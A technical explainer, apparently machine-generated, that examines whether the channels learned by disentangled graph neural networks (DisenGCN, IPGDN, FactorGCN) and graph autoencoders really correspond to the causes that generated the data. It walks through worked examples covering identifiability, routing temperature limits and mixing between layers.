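# Disentangled factors in graph neural networks and whether they match the real generative factors

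## Latent factors in graphs and what it takes for one to be real

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. People linked by acquaintance form a graph, and so do atoms linked by bonds. Each node usually has a list of numbers, called node features, that encode properties such as a person's age or an atom's element. A graph neural network (GNN) computes a new vector for each node by repeatedly combining the node's vector with those of its neighbours. A final layer then turns the vectors into predictions, such as the subject of a paper or the toxicity of a molecule. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026), a survey of uses from recommendation and drug discovery to power grids and climate modelling, reports that GNNs have become the default choice for graph data.

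Some GNNs split each node's vector into separate blocks, one for each hidden cause that supposedly shaped the graph, and their designers present the blocks as an explanation. The architecture creates these blocks, so their existence does not show that any of them corresponds to a real cause. Good predictions are not enough to show this either.

### How an ordinary network blends the neighbours

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight existing models share one form. In a single step of message passing, a node v collects a message from each neighbour w, adds the messages up, and updates its own vector:

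m(v) = Σ M(h(v), h(w), e(v,w)), summed over the neighbours w of v

h′(v) = U(h(v), m(v))

Here h(v) is the node's current vector and e(v,w) is the data recorded about the edge. M and U are learned functions, the same for every node. After k such steps, a node's vector draws on information from up to k edges away.

Suppose Anna is connected to Ben, a colleague, and Carla, a cousin. Ben has the features (1, 0), Carla has (0, 1) and Anna has (0, 0). The message function M passes on each neighbour's vector unchanged, and the update function U adds the sum of these vectors to Anna's own. After one step, Anna has (1, 1). She would also have (1, 1) if Ben and Carla swapped features, so her new vector doesn't show which features came from her colleague and which came from her cousin.

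The graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used GNN introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), distinguishes between neighbours only slightly more. It weights each neighbour by 1/√(d(v)·d(w)), where d counts a node's edges plus one for the node itself. Anna has d = 3, and Ben and Carla each have d = 2, so both enter with weight 1/√6, about 0.41, and the same weight matrix then transforms both. This crude averaging works well for prediction. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN classified 80% of nodes correctly, compared with 56% for a two-layer network without the edges.

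The formula can distinguish types of edges through e(v,w). Chemists know which bonds are single and which are double, and one of the models that Gilmer and colleagues recast in this form learns a separate matrix for each edge label. But *Exploring Edge Disentanglement for Node Classification* (2022) points out that most graph datasets have edges without attributes, even when those edges represent several kinds of relation.

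*Disentangled Graph Convolutional Networks* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2019) starts from that gap. Its motivating example is a person who connects with others for various reasons, such as work and school. Suppose Anna has forty contacts from work, family and hobbies, and the graph records every tie as the same kind of edge. *Factorizable Graph Convolutional Networks* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with friends and colleagues, and describes a "bare edge" that conceals the relationship. Ma and colleagues call an ordinary GNN "holistic" because it summarises Anna's neighbourhood as a whole. They propose representing her with a vector of K blocks instead, y = [c₁, c₂, …, c_K]. Each block, or channel, describes the aspect of Anna related to one hidden factor, and a routing procedure estimates which factor lies behind each edge.

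There is some reason to doubt that K, the number of channels, matches the number of real factors. In their experiments on real graphs, Ma and colleagues used an automatic search to choose K by performance on held-out nodes. That is a sensible way to build a classifier, but it doesn't measure how many different reasons people have for knowing each other.

### Two meanings of "factor"

Papers on this subject use "factor" for two different things. A generative factor is a real cause that varied when the data arose, such as whether Anna met a given contact at work. A latent factor is a part of a learned representation, such as channel 2, that a model treats as one hidden cause. A latent factor does not necessarily correspond to a generative factor.

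*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual formal model. A process first draws values z for the generative factors, then draws an observation x that depends on z. The learner has only x. In a disentangled representation, each latent factor changes with one generative factor and no other. Locatello and colleagues treat this as the key intuition and add that no formal definition is widely accepted.

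*Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with rendered scenes that have six factors, including the shape, size and colour of an object and the colour of the wall behind it. The latent variable for shape should change when the shape changes and stay the same when only the wall colour changes. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) compares the latent dimensions to sliders that can be set in any combination, and its theory assumes that every combination can occur. A renderer can produce every combination. In a social network, the factors for work, family and hobbies may tend to vary together, because people take up hobbies with their colleagues and hire their cousins.

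Many methods for learning such factors start from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and approximately rebuilds the input from that code alone. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises distributions that differ from a fixed prior, typically a set of independent Gaussians.

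### When the data can settle the factors

Suppose that true factors z = (z₁, …, z_K) produce the data through x = g(z), and that a model computes a code c = r(x) meant to recover them. A close fit to the data is weaker evidence of success than it looks. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, stress that generative models with completely different internal mechanisms can produce identical distributions of data. Identifiability is the property that excludes this: the observed data, in unlimited amount, fix the latent factors up to harmless changes. The permitted changes need an exact statement, and Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give one. The code c identifies z up to permutation and element-wise reparametrisation if there are a permutation π of 1, …, K and invertible functions h₁, …, h_K of a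 single number such that

cⱼ = hⱼ(z_π(j)) for every j.

The factors are identifiable in this sense if the equation holds for every model in the class under consideration that exactly reproduces the data distribution.

The permutation means that family may turn up in c₁ and work in c₂. This changes only the numbering of the factors, which *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) considers unimportant for many later uses. Someone has to look at examples to name the factors in any case. The functions hⱼ can change the scale, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit, or stretch it unevenly. If hⱼ is continuous, it always rises or always falls, so c₁ still ranks people by the strength of their family ties, though possibly in reverse. Twice the value of c₁ need not mean family ties twice as strong. But c₁ still responds only to family, as its interpretation requires.

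A channel in a GNN is normally a block of several numbers, so the definition needs a small extension. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) gives a definition that allows an invertible matrix to scramble the numbers within each block and allows the blocks to change places. Scrambling within the family block is harmless for the same reason as before, but numbers from the work block may not be mixed into it.

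To see what goes wrong when they do, let z₁ be the strength of Anna's work ties and z₂ that of her family ties, each an independent standard Gaussian across the population. Consider the code

c₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, c₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The new coordinates keep all the information, since z₁ = (c₁ − c₂)/√2 and z₂ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2. They are again independent standard Gaussians, so their distribution doesn't reveal that the factors are mixed. Yet a person with z = (2, 0), all colleagues, and a person with z = (0, 2), all relatives, have the same c₁, about 1.41. A high c₁ can mean many colleagues, a large family, or some of each, so no single label describes it accurately.

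This rotation is the standard example of failure in linear factor analysis, where infinitely many solutions have the same likelihood, as Moran and Aragam show. Eastwood and colleagues use a linearly mixed code to distinguish containing information about the factors from disentangling them. A simple linear predictor recovers the true factors perfectly from this code, but the code's disentanglement score is 0, the worst possible. A coordinate's score is one minus the entropy of its importance shares across the K factors, with logarithms to base K. In the example, c₁ matters equally for both factors, so its shares are ½ and ½, the entropy is 1 and the score is 0. Finding that a channel "contains information about" family ties is therefore weak evidence that it is a family channel. Locatello and colleagues proved that completely mixed alternatives exist for any independent factors with a density,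 not only Gaussian ones, unless further assumptions exclude them.

### Three claims about the same channels

Someone who presents K channels as an explanation may be claiming that the channels carry different information, that they describe what the network computes, or that they match the process that generated the data. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

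Difference is the easiest to show. Ma and colleagues trained their network with eight channels on a synthetic graph with eight planted factors and plotted the correlations among the 64 numbers in its node vectors. The plot has eight clear blocks along the diagonal, so they conclude that the channels are likely capturing mutually exclusive information. This is a fair reading, although correlation detects only linear dependence. Low correlation between channels is little evidence of which information each one holds, because the rotated coordinates c₁ and c₂ above also have zero correlation.

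Channels can also differ from one another without explaining how the network reaches its output. Suppose a GNN predicts whether Anna will change employers, and its last layer multiplies the hobby channel by zero. The hobby channel may be quite unlike the other two, but it has no effect on the prediction and so can't explain it.

Supporting the claim about the network's computation requires changing something and checking how the output responds. Explanations that pass this test are usually called faithful. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) divides faithfulness into sufficiency and necessity. An explanation is sufficient to the extent that the prediction stays the same when everything outside it changes, and necessary to the extent that the prediction changes when the explanation itself does. An explanation can look plausible without being faithful. The same paper proves that,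 for some tasks, a smallest subgraph that distinguishes the classes has zero faithfulness.

A faithful channel may still not match any single factor that generated the data. Suppose Anna's colleagues and climbing partners live in her town and her relatives live elsewhere. A GNN with two channels gathers her local contacts in one and her distant contacts in the other, and uses both to predict whether she will move house. Blanking the local channel flips the prediction, so the network does rely on local contacts. But work produced some of those ties and climbing produced the rest, so the channel merges two generative factors.

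The same split appears in trained networks. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) generates example graphs to show what a trained GNN associates with each class. One test network detected a planted pattern of four fully connected nodes with an accuracy of 0.9964. The generated graphs suggested that it was using a looser rule, satisfied by the planted pattern and seven others, and the network did tend to misclassify graphs that contained those seven. The explanation therefore correctly described the network's rule, which differed from the rule behind the labels. In a similar benchmark, the planted pattern is a "house", a square with a triangle for a roof. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square or the triangle alone also leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases.

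Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* that a trained GNN may rely on an entirely different rationale from the planted one. It is then a mistake to mark down an explanation of that GNN for missing the planted pattern. Conversely, an explanation that reproduces the planted pattern may misdescribe the network.

Suppose Anna joins a chess club and gains five contacts there, with her job and relatives unchanged. If the channels match the process that generated the graph, her hobby channel should change while her work and family channels stay the same. Checking this requires either making such a change deliberately or using data whose factors are already known, and a graph with only edges includes neither such a change nor known factors. Even with a perfect match, we wouldn't know how the network uses its channels, because the last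 layer could still give no weight to two of the three.

The main question about disentangled GNNs is whether their factors match the process that generated the data, because a name such as "the family channel" implies that they do. A person auditing a model needs an accurate account of what the model does. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines both needs using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. In a test with a loan-default model, hypothetical applicants set their top-ranked features to the average, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the version of the method that credits only features the model uses. For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, the version that spreads credit over correlated features found more of the 40.

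The two versions can contradict each other. Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without giving it body mass index. The version that follows the data still assigned importance to body mass index, because it correlates with features the model was given. That may be useful for studying mortality, but an auditor who took it for a description of the model would wrongly conclude that the model uses body mass index.

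## Networks that sort neighbours or edges by latent factor

DisenGCN (Ma and colleagues) estimates which latent factor explains each edge and sends the neighbour's features mainly to the channel for that factor. FactorGCN (Yang and colleagues) gives every edge a separate weight for each factor. Neither network receives information about the real factors behind the edges. Both learn their sorting from the labels of an ordinary prediction task, so what a channel represents depends on what helps with that task.

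### Routing neighbours to channels

A DisenGCN layer computes a new vector for one node at a time, here Anna, from her features and those of her neighbours. It starts by projecting each of these people into K channels:

z(i,k) = σ(W_kᵀx(i) + b_k) / ‖σ(W_kᵀx(i) + b_k)‖

Here x(i) is the feature vector of node i. Each channel has its own matrix W_k and offset b_k, which are the same for all nodes. The function σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Dividing by the vector's length stops a neighbour with unusually rich features, such as a long text, from dominating the result. Ideally, z(Ben,1) describes Ben's work and z(Ben,2) his family. For datasets without node features, Ma and colleagues use each node's list of contacts instead.

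If Anna's profile is thin, her own projections are a poor basis for her channels. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who reads but never posts. The layer therefore fills in each channel from her neighbours, ideally using only those she knows because of that channel's factor. Two hypotheses guide the choice. The first is that factor k is the likely reason for Anna's ties to a set of people if the set is large and its members resemble each other in aspect k. For example, twenty contacts who share an employer probably know her through work, even if her own profile names no employer. The second is that factor k is the likely reason for a single tie if Anna and that neighbour resemble each other in aspect k.

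The procedure combines the two. It begins by setting the centre c_k of each channel to Anna's own projection, z(u,k), where u stands for Anna. It then alternates between two updates:

p(v,k) = exp(z(v,k)·c_k/τ) / Σ exp(z(v,j)·c_j/τ), summed over all K channels j

c_k = z(u,k) + Σ p(v,k) z(v,k), summed over the neighbours v, then rescaled to length 1

The number p(v,k) is the estimated probability that factor k explains the tie to neighbour v. It depends on the dot product z(v,k)·c_k, which measures how similar the neighbour is to the centre in that channel. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The second update searches for a cluster by moving each centre towards the neighbours assigned to it. The term z(u,k) includes Anna's own features in every update. The published experiments use seven passes, after which the layer joins c₁ to c_K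 end to end to form Anna's new vector.

Every step is differentiable, so training on classification errors can adjust W_k and b_k through the routing. The routing adds no parameters. The K matrices start out different because they are initialised randomly, and Ma and colleagues argue that the channels stay different because each receives a different subset of the neighbours. How far this is true depends on how decisively the routing assigns neighbours to channels.

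### A ceiling on the routing probabilities

Suppose there are two channels, and Ben's similarity to Anna's centre is 0.9 in the work channel and 0.1 in the family channel. At temperature 1, the probability that he belongs to the work channel is

e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.1) = 2.460 / (2.460 + 1.105) ≈ 0.69.

At temperature 0.1, the exponents become 9 and 1, and the probability rises above 0.999. The temperature therefore determines whether the same evidence gives a mild preference or a near-certain assignment.

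Further passes don't necessarily sharpen the result. If Ben is Anna's only neighbour, the first update at temperature 1 gives the family centre 0.31 of his weight. This pulls the family centre towards him, raising his similarity to it from 0.10 to 0.38, while his similarity to the work centre rises only from 0.90 to 0.96. His probability for the work channel therefore drops from 0.69 to 0.64, and it settles near 0.63. At temperature 0.1 the family centre hardly moves, and the probability stays above 0.999.

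With more channels, temperature 1 becomes a severe restriction. ReLU leaves no negative numbers in the projections, and the centres are sums of projections with positive weights. All similarities therefore lie between 0 and 1. The most decisive case possible is a neighbour with similarity 1 in one channel and 0 in all the others, which gives a probability of

e / (e + K − 1).

With eight channels, this maximum is e/(e + 7), or about 0.28. However clearly a neighbour belongs to one channel, at least 72% of its weight goes to the other seven.

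| Channels | Equal split | Highest possible at τ = 1 | Highest possible at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | above 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | above 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.28 | above 0.999 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.15 | 0.999 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.08 | 0.999 |

Ma and colleagues set τ to 1 and let an automatic search choose between 4 and 32 channels for the first layer, so the ceiling applies to their main experiments. They say that a smaller τ, such as 0.1, should make the network easier to interpret.

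Suppose Anna's contacts are 35 colleagues and 5 relatives, and the network has eight channels. A neighbour's probability for a channel can be no lower than 1/(1 + 7e), or about 0.05, and no higher than about 0.28. The five relatives can therefore contribute at most 5 × 0.28 = 1.4 to the family channel, while the 35 colleagues contribute at least 35 × 0.05 = 1.75. Even in the best case, the family channel receives more weight from colleagues than from relatives. Ma et al. wanted each channel to draw only on the neighbours connected for the relevant reason, but their formula can't do that at temperature 1. Differences between the channels probably come more from the matrices W_k than from the routing.

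The ceiling depends on ReLU. With an activation function that allows negative values, similarities could fall as low as −1, and the ceiling for eight channels would rise to e²/(e² + 7), about 0.51. The ceiling also depends on dividing each neighbour's weight among the channels. It doesn't apply to the version of the layer in CogDL, an open-source library for graph learning, which has the same default temperature of 1 but divides each channel's weight among a node's neighbours. *Modeling Inter-Intra Heterogeneity for Graph Federated Learning* (2024), which applies the routing to graphs held by separate owners, also keeps the temperature τ at 1 and cites Ma and colleagues for the choice.

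Work on image networks gives another reason to check what the routing does after training. DisenGCN's routing is partly inspired by capsule networks, which route the outputs of small groups of neurons to groups in the next layer, in principle by a route that depends on the image. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) trained such networks to 99.2% accuracy on distorted handwritten digits and measured how much the routes varied between images. The routes were almost static, and once a group was active, its target was mostly predetermined. The same may not be true of graph networks, but the result shows that a network can classify well without using its routing to distinguish between inputs.

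### What the convergence theorem proves

Ma and colleagues prove that their routing is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden categories. EM alternates between estimating each data point's category and re-estimating the properties of the categories. Here the hidden category is the reason two nodes are connected.

The proof models the projections with a mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions, which are distributions over unit vectors with density proportional to exp(κ μ·x). A large κ concentrates the vectors around the direction μ, and κ = 0 spreads them evenly over the sphere. The model assumes that Anna knows each neighbour for exactly one reason and that all K reasons are equally likely beforehand. In the channel for that reason, the neighbour's projection scatters around Anna's centre with κ = 1/τ. In every other channel, it is equally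 likely to point in any direction. Anna's own projections scatter around her centres with κ = 1.

Under these assumptions, the update for p(v,k) gives the exact probability of each reason given the current centres. The update for c_k gives the best centres for those probabilities. Neither step can lower the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the projections. Because the likelihood also has an upper bound, it must level off.

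The second step matches the stated model exactly only at τ = 1. At other temperatures, finding the best centre would require multiplying the neighbours' sum by 1/τ, which the published update does not do. The update becomes exact again if Anna's own projections also scatter with κ = 1/τ, so the guarantee can hold at lower temperatures too.

The theorem describes the end point as an estimate that maximises the likelihood, but the proof does not establish this, because a likelihood that never falls can still get stuck below its maximum. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, showed that this happens to EM even under favourable conditions, with unlimited data and well-separated groups of equal size. In their construction, two groups lie fairly close together and a third lies far away. One estimated centre settles between the two nearby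 groups, while the other two share the distant one. The likelihood there can be arbitrarily worse than at the true centres. They also proved that the probability of EM ending at a bad solution from random starting points approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of groups grows.

DisenGCN differs in that its distributions aren't Gaussian, each channel has its own space with a single centre, and the search starts from Anna's projections instead of random points. It may well get stuck less often, but the argument that the likelihood never falls isn't enough to show that.

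Even reaching the global maximum wouldn't show that the channels match the true factors, because the theorem holds the matrices W_k fixed and considers one neighbourhood at a time. If training produced two matrices that each extract a blend of work and family, the routing would converge just as reliably, and its centres would describe the two blends. The assumed distribution also describes the network's projections poorly. With ReLU and eight numbers per channel, all projections fall in a region covering 1/256 of the sphere, but the model assumes that projections for irrelevant channels are equally likely to fall anywhere on it.

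The assumption that nodes connected by a factor resemble each other in that factor can also fail. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Hyperedges through the Lens of Category Theory*, study hypergraphs, in which one edge can join any number of nodes. They point out that researchers from different fields may meet to solve a problem because they know different things. Genes that act in the same biological pathway likewise needn't have similar activity levels. Their method computes a group's representation for factor k twice, once by separating the factors before combining the nodes and once by combining the nodes first. If the results match, the network treats factor k as relevant to the group. This avoids assuming similarity, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that building in an ideal property of this kind doesn't theoretically guarantee disentanglement. They rely on experience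 that such criteria tend to work.

### A penalty on dependence between channels

DisenGCN's routing does not explicitly prevent two channels from carrying the same information. In *Independence Promoted Graph Disentangled Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) give the example of "roommate" and "classmate", two reasons for a tie that overlap so much that separate channels would be redundant. Their network, IPGDN, keeps this routing and adds a penalty based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

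HSIC rests on a simple idea. If two quantities depend on each other, observations that are alike in one will tend to be alike in the other. Given n paired observations, let A be the n × n table of similarities between observations according to the first quantity, and B the same table for the second. Then

HSIC = tr(A R B R) / (n − 1)²,

where R is the identity matrix minus 1/n in every entry, which centres the tables, and tr is the sum of the diagonal. The value is large when the two centred tables agree. IPGDN computes it for each pair of channels at its last layer, adds up the results over the labelled nodes, multiplies the sum by a weight λ and adds it to the classification loss.

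The dependence HSIC can detect varies with the similarity function. With a Gaussian similarity function and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the quantities are independent. Liu and colleagues use the ordinary product instead, and note that this version detects only second-order dependence, the kind that covariance measures. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) adds that an HSIC of zero then implies independence only for Gaussian data. For example, if x is symmetric around zero and y = x², y depends completely on x, but their covariance is zero.

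The choice of observations is a more basic problem. Whether work and family ties are independent depends on how they vary from person to person, so the natural observations are people. The published formula instead uses the individual numbers inside one person's channels, pairing each number in channel 1 with the number at the same position in channel 2. With the ordinary product as the similarity, the penalty reduces to the squared covariance of these pairs.

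As published, the penalty doesn't guarantee even the weakest of the three claims, that the channels carry different information. Suppose the population has two kinds of people and each channel has four numbers. Channel 1 is (0.7, 0.7, 0, 0) for one kind and (0, 0, 0.7, 0.7) for the other. Channel 2 is channel 1 with the middle two numbers swapped, so it is (0.7, 0, 0.7, 0) for the first kind and (0, 0.7, 0, 0.7) for the second. Either channel identifies the kind of person, so both carry the same information. But the covariance between the channels within each person is zero, so the penalty is also zero.

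The strength of the penalty, λ, also matters. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on Cora, a network of papers linked by citations, was stable for small λ but dropped sharply once λ exceeded about 0.0000125. They concluded that overemphasising independence is a mistake.

### Letting one edge belong to several factors

DisenGCN's probabilities for a neighbour must add up to 1, so a tie that is strongly about work has to be less about everything else. Yang and colleagues object that two people can be friends, colleagues and residents of the same city all at once. FactorGCN therefore decides separately for each factor f how far an edge belongs to it:

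E_f(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Ψ_f(h′(i), h′(j))))

The linear map h′(i) = W h(i) transforms node i's vector, and Ψ_f is a small learned network that scores the pair for factor f. The sigmoid function turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1. The weights for all edges under factor f form a factor graph, a copy of the input graph that keeps mainly the edges attributed to f.

If the edge between Anna and Ben scores 2.2 for work and 1.4 for living in the same town, the sigmoid gives weights of 0.90 and 0.80, so the edge belongs strongly to both factor graphs. DisenGCN's formula would turn the same scores into 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 1. The sigmoid can also give an edge a weight near 0 for every factor, which effectively removes it from the calculation. The scores have no fixed limits, so DisenGCN's ceiling does not apply.

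Each factor graph then produces its own block of Anna's new vector. FactorGCN multiplies her neighbours' vectors by a matrix W, adds them up using the weights of factor graph f and the usual correction for the number of neighbours, and applies a nonlinear function. All factors share the same matrix, so any difference between Anna's blocks within a single layer must come from the edge weights. This makes the source of a difference easier to trace than in DisenGCN, where it can also come from the separate projection matrix for each channel.

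The freedom to choose each weight separately creates a new problem, because all the factor graphs could turn out the same. FactorGCN counters this with a discriminator, an additional network that receives one factor graph at a time and tries to tell which of them it is. All factor graphs come with the same node features, so only their edge weights can give the answer away. The training loss is

L = L_task + λ L_d,

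where L_d is the average of −log q and q is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the right answer. With four identical factor graphs, the discriminator could do no better than guess, and L_d would be at least log 4, about 1.39. If it can always tell them apart with confidence, L_d approaches 0. Unlike the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, this one has no opponent. The factor graphs and the discriminator train together to lower the same loss.

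The discriminator loss L_d is low when the factor graphs have recognisably different structures, whether or not they are correct. For example, it can be low if one factor graph keeps Anna's colleagues and another keeps her relatives, and just as low if one keeps contacts who live nearby and the other keeps contacts who live far away. The task loss may favour one split over the other, but only if that split helps with prediction. The discriminator does encourage some consistency, since factor graph 1 has to be recognisable as number 1 across different input graphs, but a wrong split can meet that requirement if it is wrong in the same way each time.

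Yang and colleagues say that their method, unlike DisenGCN, analyses the whole graph at once. The discriminator does take in a complete factor graph, but the weight of each edge depends only on the current vectors of its two endpoints. In the first layer, these are just the two nodes' own features.

### Later variants

In *LGD-GCN*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that DisenGCN's channels don't keep the same meaning across the graph, because the routing uses only one neighbourhood at a time. They plotted the channels of a DisenGCN trained on a synthetic graph with four planted factors. The plot contained many small clusters with the channels mixed together, rather than one region per channel. Their network assigns each channel a single Gaussian distribution for the whole graph and penalises vectors that stray from its centre. A further term pushes different channels into different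 regions. The network then links nodes with similar vectors in a given channel, even if they share no edge in the original graph, and passes messages along these new links. The links are particularly useful in sparse graphs. Papers in Cora have 3.9 neighbours on average, so a paper often has fewer neighbours than an eight-channel network has channels.

The global Gaussians are useful because "the family channel" should mean the same thing for Anna as for a stranger across the graph. But they don't determine what a channel means, so one that merges work and climbing everywhere would still satisfy the penalty.

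*Adversarial Graph Disentanglement* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) handles overlapping reasons differently. Its network, ADGCN, calculates two sets of weights from the same similarities. One divides each neighbour's weight among the channels, as in DisenGCN. The other divides each channel's weight among the neighbours, so the same neighbour can be important in several channels. A discriminator also helps separate the channels' distributions.

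The routing idea is still in use, sometimes for other purposes. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it in *GJDNet* to try to protect a GNN from an attacker who adds misleading edges. They assume that K latent factors lie behind the edges, including factors created by the attack, and confine each neighbour's influence mainly to the channels where it fits. A false edge should then damage a few channels instead of the whole vector. The channels can limit the damage this way without matching the real reasons for the genuine edges.

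### Channels mix again in the next layer

Most of these networks stack several layers. The second layer takes the first layer's whole output vector y = [c₁, c₂, …, c_K] as input, and each of its matrices W_k multiplies all of it. Channel 1 of the second layer can therefore draw on every channel of the first. The CogDL code, for example, transforms the complete input vector with one weight matrix and then splits the result into channels.

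Suppose that the first layer works perfectly, with Anna's work ties in channel 1 and her family ties in channel 2. If the second layer's first matrix gives both channels equal weight, that layer's first channel mixes work and family. This is the same problem as in the rotated code discussed earlier, but here the network creates it after separating the factors correctly. Training may leave the connections between different channels weak, but neither the architecture nor the loss of DisenGCN encourages this. Ma and colleagues also allow later layers to have fewer channels than earlier ones, and present this as a way to learn hierarchical representations. That may be a sensible way to build complex features from simple ones, but it means that a channel's name, such as "family", can't simply carry over from one layer to the next.

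FactorGCN mixes its factors in the same way. It joins the blocks after each layer, and the next layer multiplies the joined vector by a single matrix. Yang and colleagues used two to four layers in their main experiments. Ma and colleagues used five layers for DisenGCN on citation graphs, a number they found by automatic search. IPGDN applies its independence penalty only to the last layer, so it doesn't stop earlier layers from mixing the factors.

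This weakens the claim that the channels describe what the network computes, but the claim is still partly true. DisenGCN's final step multiplies each number in the last layer's channels by a weight and adds up the results, so each class score splits exactly into one contribution per channel, plus a constant. An auditor can correctly report how much channel 3 contributed to the prediction that Anna will change employers, but it is hard to explain what channel 3 contains.

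In a deep network, the routing probabilities aren't enough to answer that question. If the last of five layers gives Ben a probability of 0.05 for the family channel, Ben's current vector contributed little to that channel. But the vector already contains information from up to four edges away, and the four earlier layers may have blended all the factors in it. Information about families may also have reached Anna through Ben's contribution to another channel. If each of the five layers has eight channels, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences of channels across the layers. A list of Anna's neighbours with their last-layer probabilities shows only the last step of each sequence.

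A network can stack layers without this mixing. *DisenSemi* (2024) computes one set of edge weights per factor, much as FactorGCN does, then runs several layers of message passing separately within each factor graph and joins the results only at the end. *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts* (2026) sorts edges into those that bear on the label and "shortcuts" that merely correlate with it, and gives each group its own multi-layer GNN. In both designs, a reader can trace each part of the final representation back to a single set of edge weights, however deep the network is.

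## Models that learn factors by reconstructing or comparing graphs

Unlike DisenGCN and FactorGCN, some models learn their factors from the graph without using labels. Most are autoencoders, but one compares altered copies of the same graph. Their designers add something to the architecture or the loss that is meant to split the learned representation into factors.

### The variational graph autoencoder

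Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, adapted the VAE to graphs. The encoder is a two-layer GCN that reads the node features X and the edges A. For each coordinate of a node's code, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the model draws the node's vector z(i) from the resulting Gaussian. The decoder has no learned parameters. It calculates the probability of an edge from the inner product, or dot product, of two node vectors:

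p(edge between i and j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z(i)·z(j)))

If Anna has the vector (2, 0) and Ben has (1.5, 0.5), their dot product is 3 and the probability of an edge between them is 0.95. Anna's dot product with a stranger at (−1, 1) is −2, so the probability of an edge is 0.12.

Training maximises

L = E[log p(A | Z)] − KL(q(Z | X, A) ‖ p(Z)),

where Z collects all the node vectors, q is the encoder's distribution over them and p(Z) is the prior. The first term rewards high probabilities for edges that exist and low ones for pairs without an edge. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to penalise codes that stray from the prior. With the usual prior of independent standard Gaussians, a single coordinate costs

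½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1 for every node, and the coordinate then carries no information. A coordinate with μ = 2 and s = 0.5 has a penalty of about 2.3. The model therefore stores information about a node only if doing so improves the predicted edges enough to outweigh the penalty.

The two terms conflict. Nodes near the centre of the prior have dot products near 0, which gives them an edge probability of about 0.5, far too high for most pairs in a sparse graph. Kipf and Welling acknowledge that the decoder pushes vectors away from the centre and that a Gaussian prior may be a poor choice for it. They measured link prediction by the AUC, the probability that a real edge scores higher than an unconnected pair. On the citation network PubMed, a version without the prior reached 96.4% and the variational model 94.4%, but the variational model did slightly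 better on Cora.

Nothing in this model divides the code into factors. Kipf and Welling describe its representations as interpretable and illustrate them with a plot of Cora's papers coloured by subject. Such a plot can show that related papers lie close together, but not that any single coordinate has a meaning. The decoder doesn't give the coordinates a meaning either, since rotating all the node vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged. *Exploring Variational Graph Autoencoders for Distribution Grid Data Generation* (2025) reports that this decoder is still the default in PyTorch Geometric, a popular library for GNNs, but questions whether dot products alone can capture how power networks form.

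### Separate codes for nodes, edges and both

*Interpretable Deep Graph Generation with Node-edge Co-disentanglement* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced NED-VAE, which encodes a whole graph instead of each node. The paper's example is a computer network. Some causes, such as how busy the processors are, affect only the computers, and some, such as the distances between machines, affect only the links. Others affect both, such as heavy downloading, which raises the amount of data on a computer and the traffic on its links.

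NED-VAE has a code for each kind of cause. One encoder computes z_f from the node attributes F alone, a second computes z_e from the edge attributes E alone, and a third computes the joint code z_g from both. One decoder rebuilds F from z_f and z_g, and another rebuilds E from z_e and z_g. The objective is

L = E[log p(F | z_f, z_g) + log p(E | z_e, z_g)] − β[KL(z_f) + KL(z_e) + KL(z_g)],

where KL(z_f) is short for the divergence between the encoder's distribution for z_f and a prior of independent standard Gaussians. Raising β strengthens the pull towards that prior, and so towards independence.

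It also has a side effect. Averaged over all graphs, the penalty is the sum of three quantities: the information that the codes carry about the graph, the dependence between the three codes, and the distance of each code's overall distribution from its prior. A large β reduces all three, so it worsens the reconstruction as well as reducing dependence. Guo and colleagues therefore derive variants that weight the parts separately. One of them, NED-HCVAE, penalises only the dependence between the codes, which they measure by the total correlation:

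TC = KL(q(z_e, z_f, z_g) ‖ q(z_e) q(z_f) q(z_g)).

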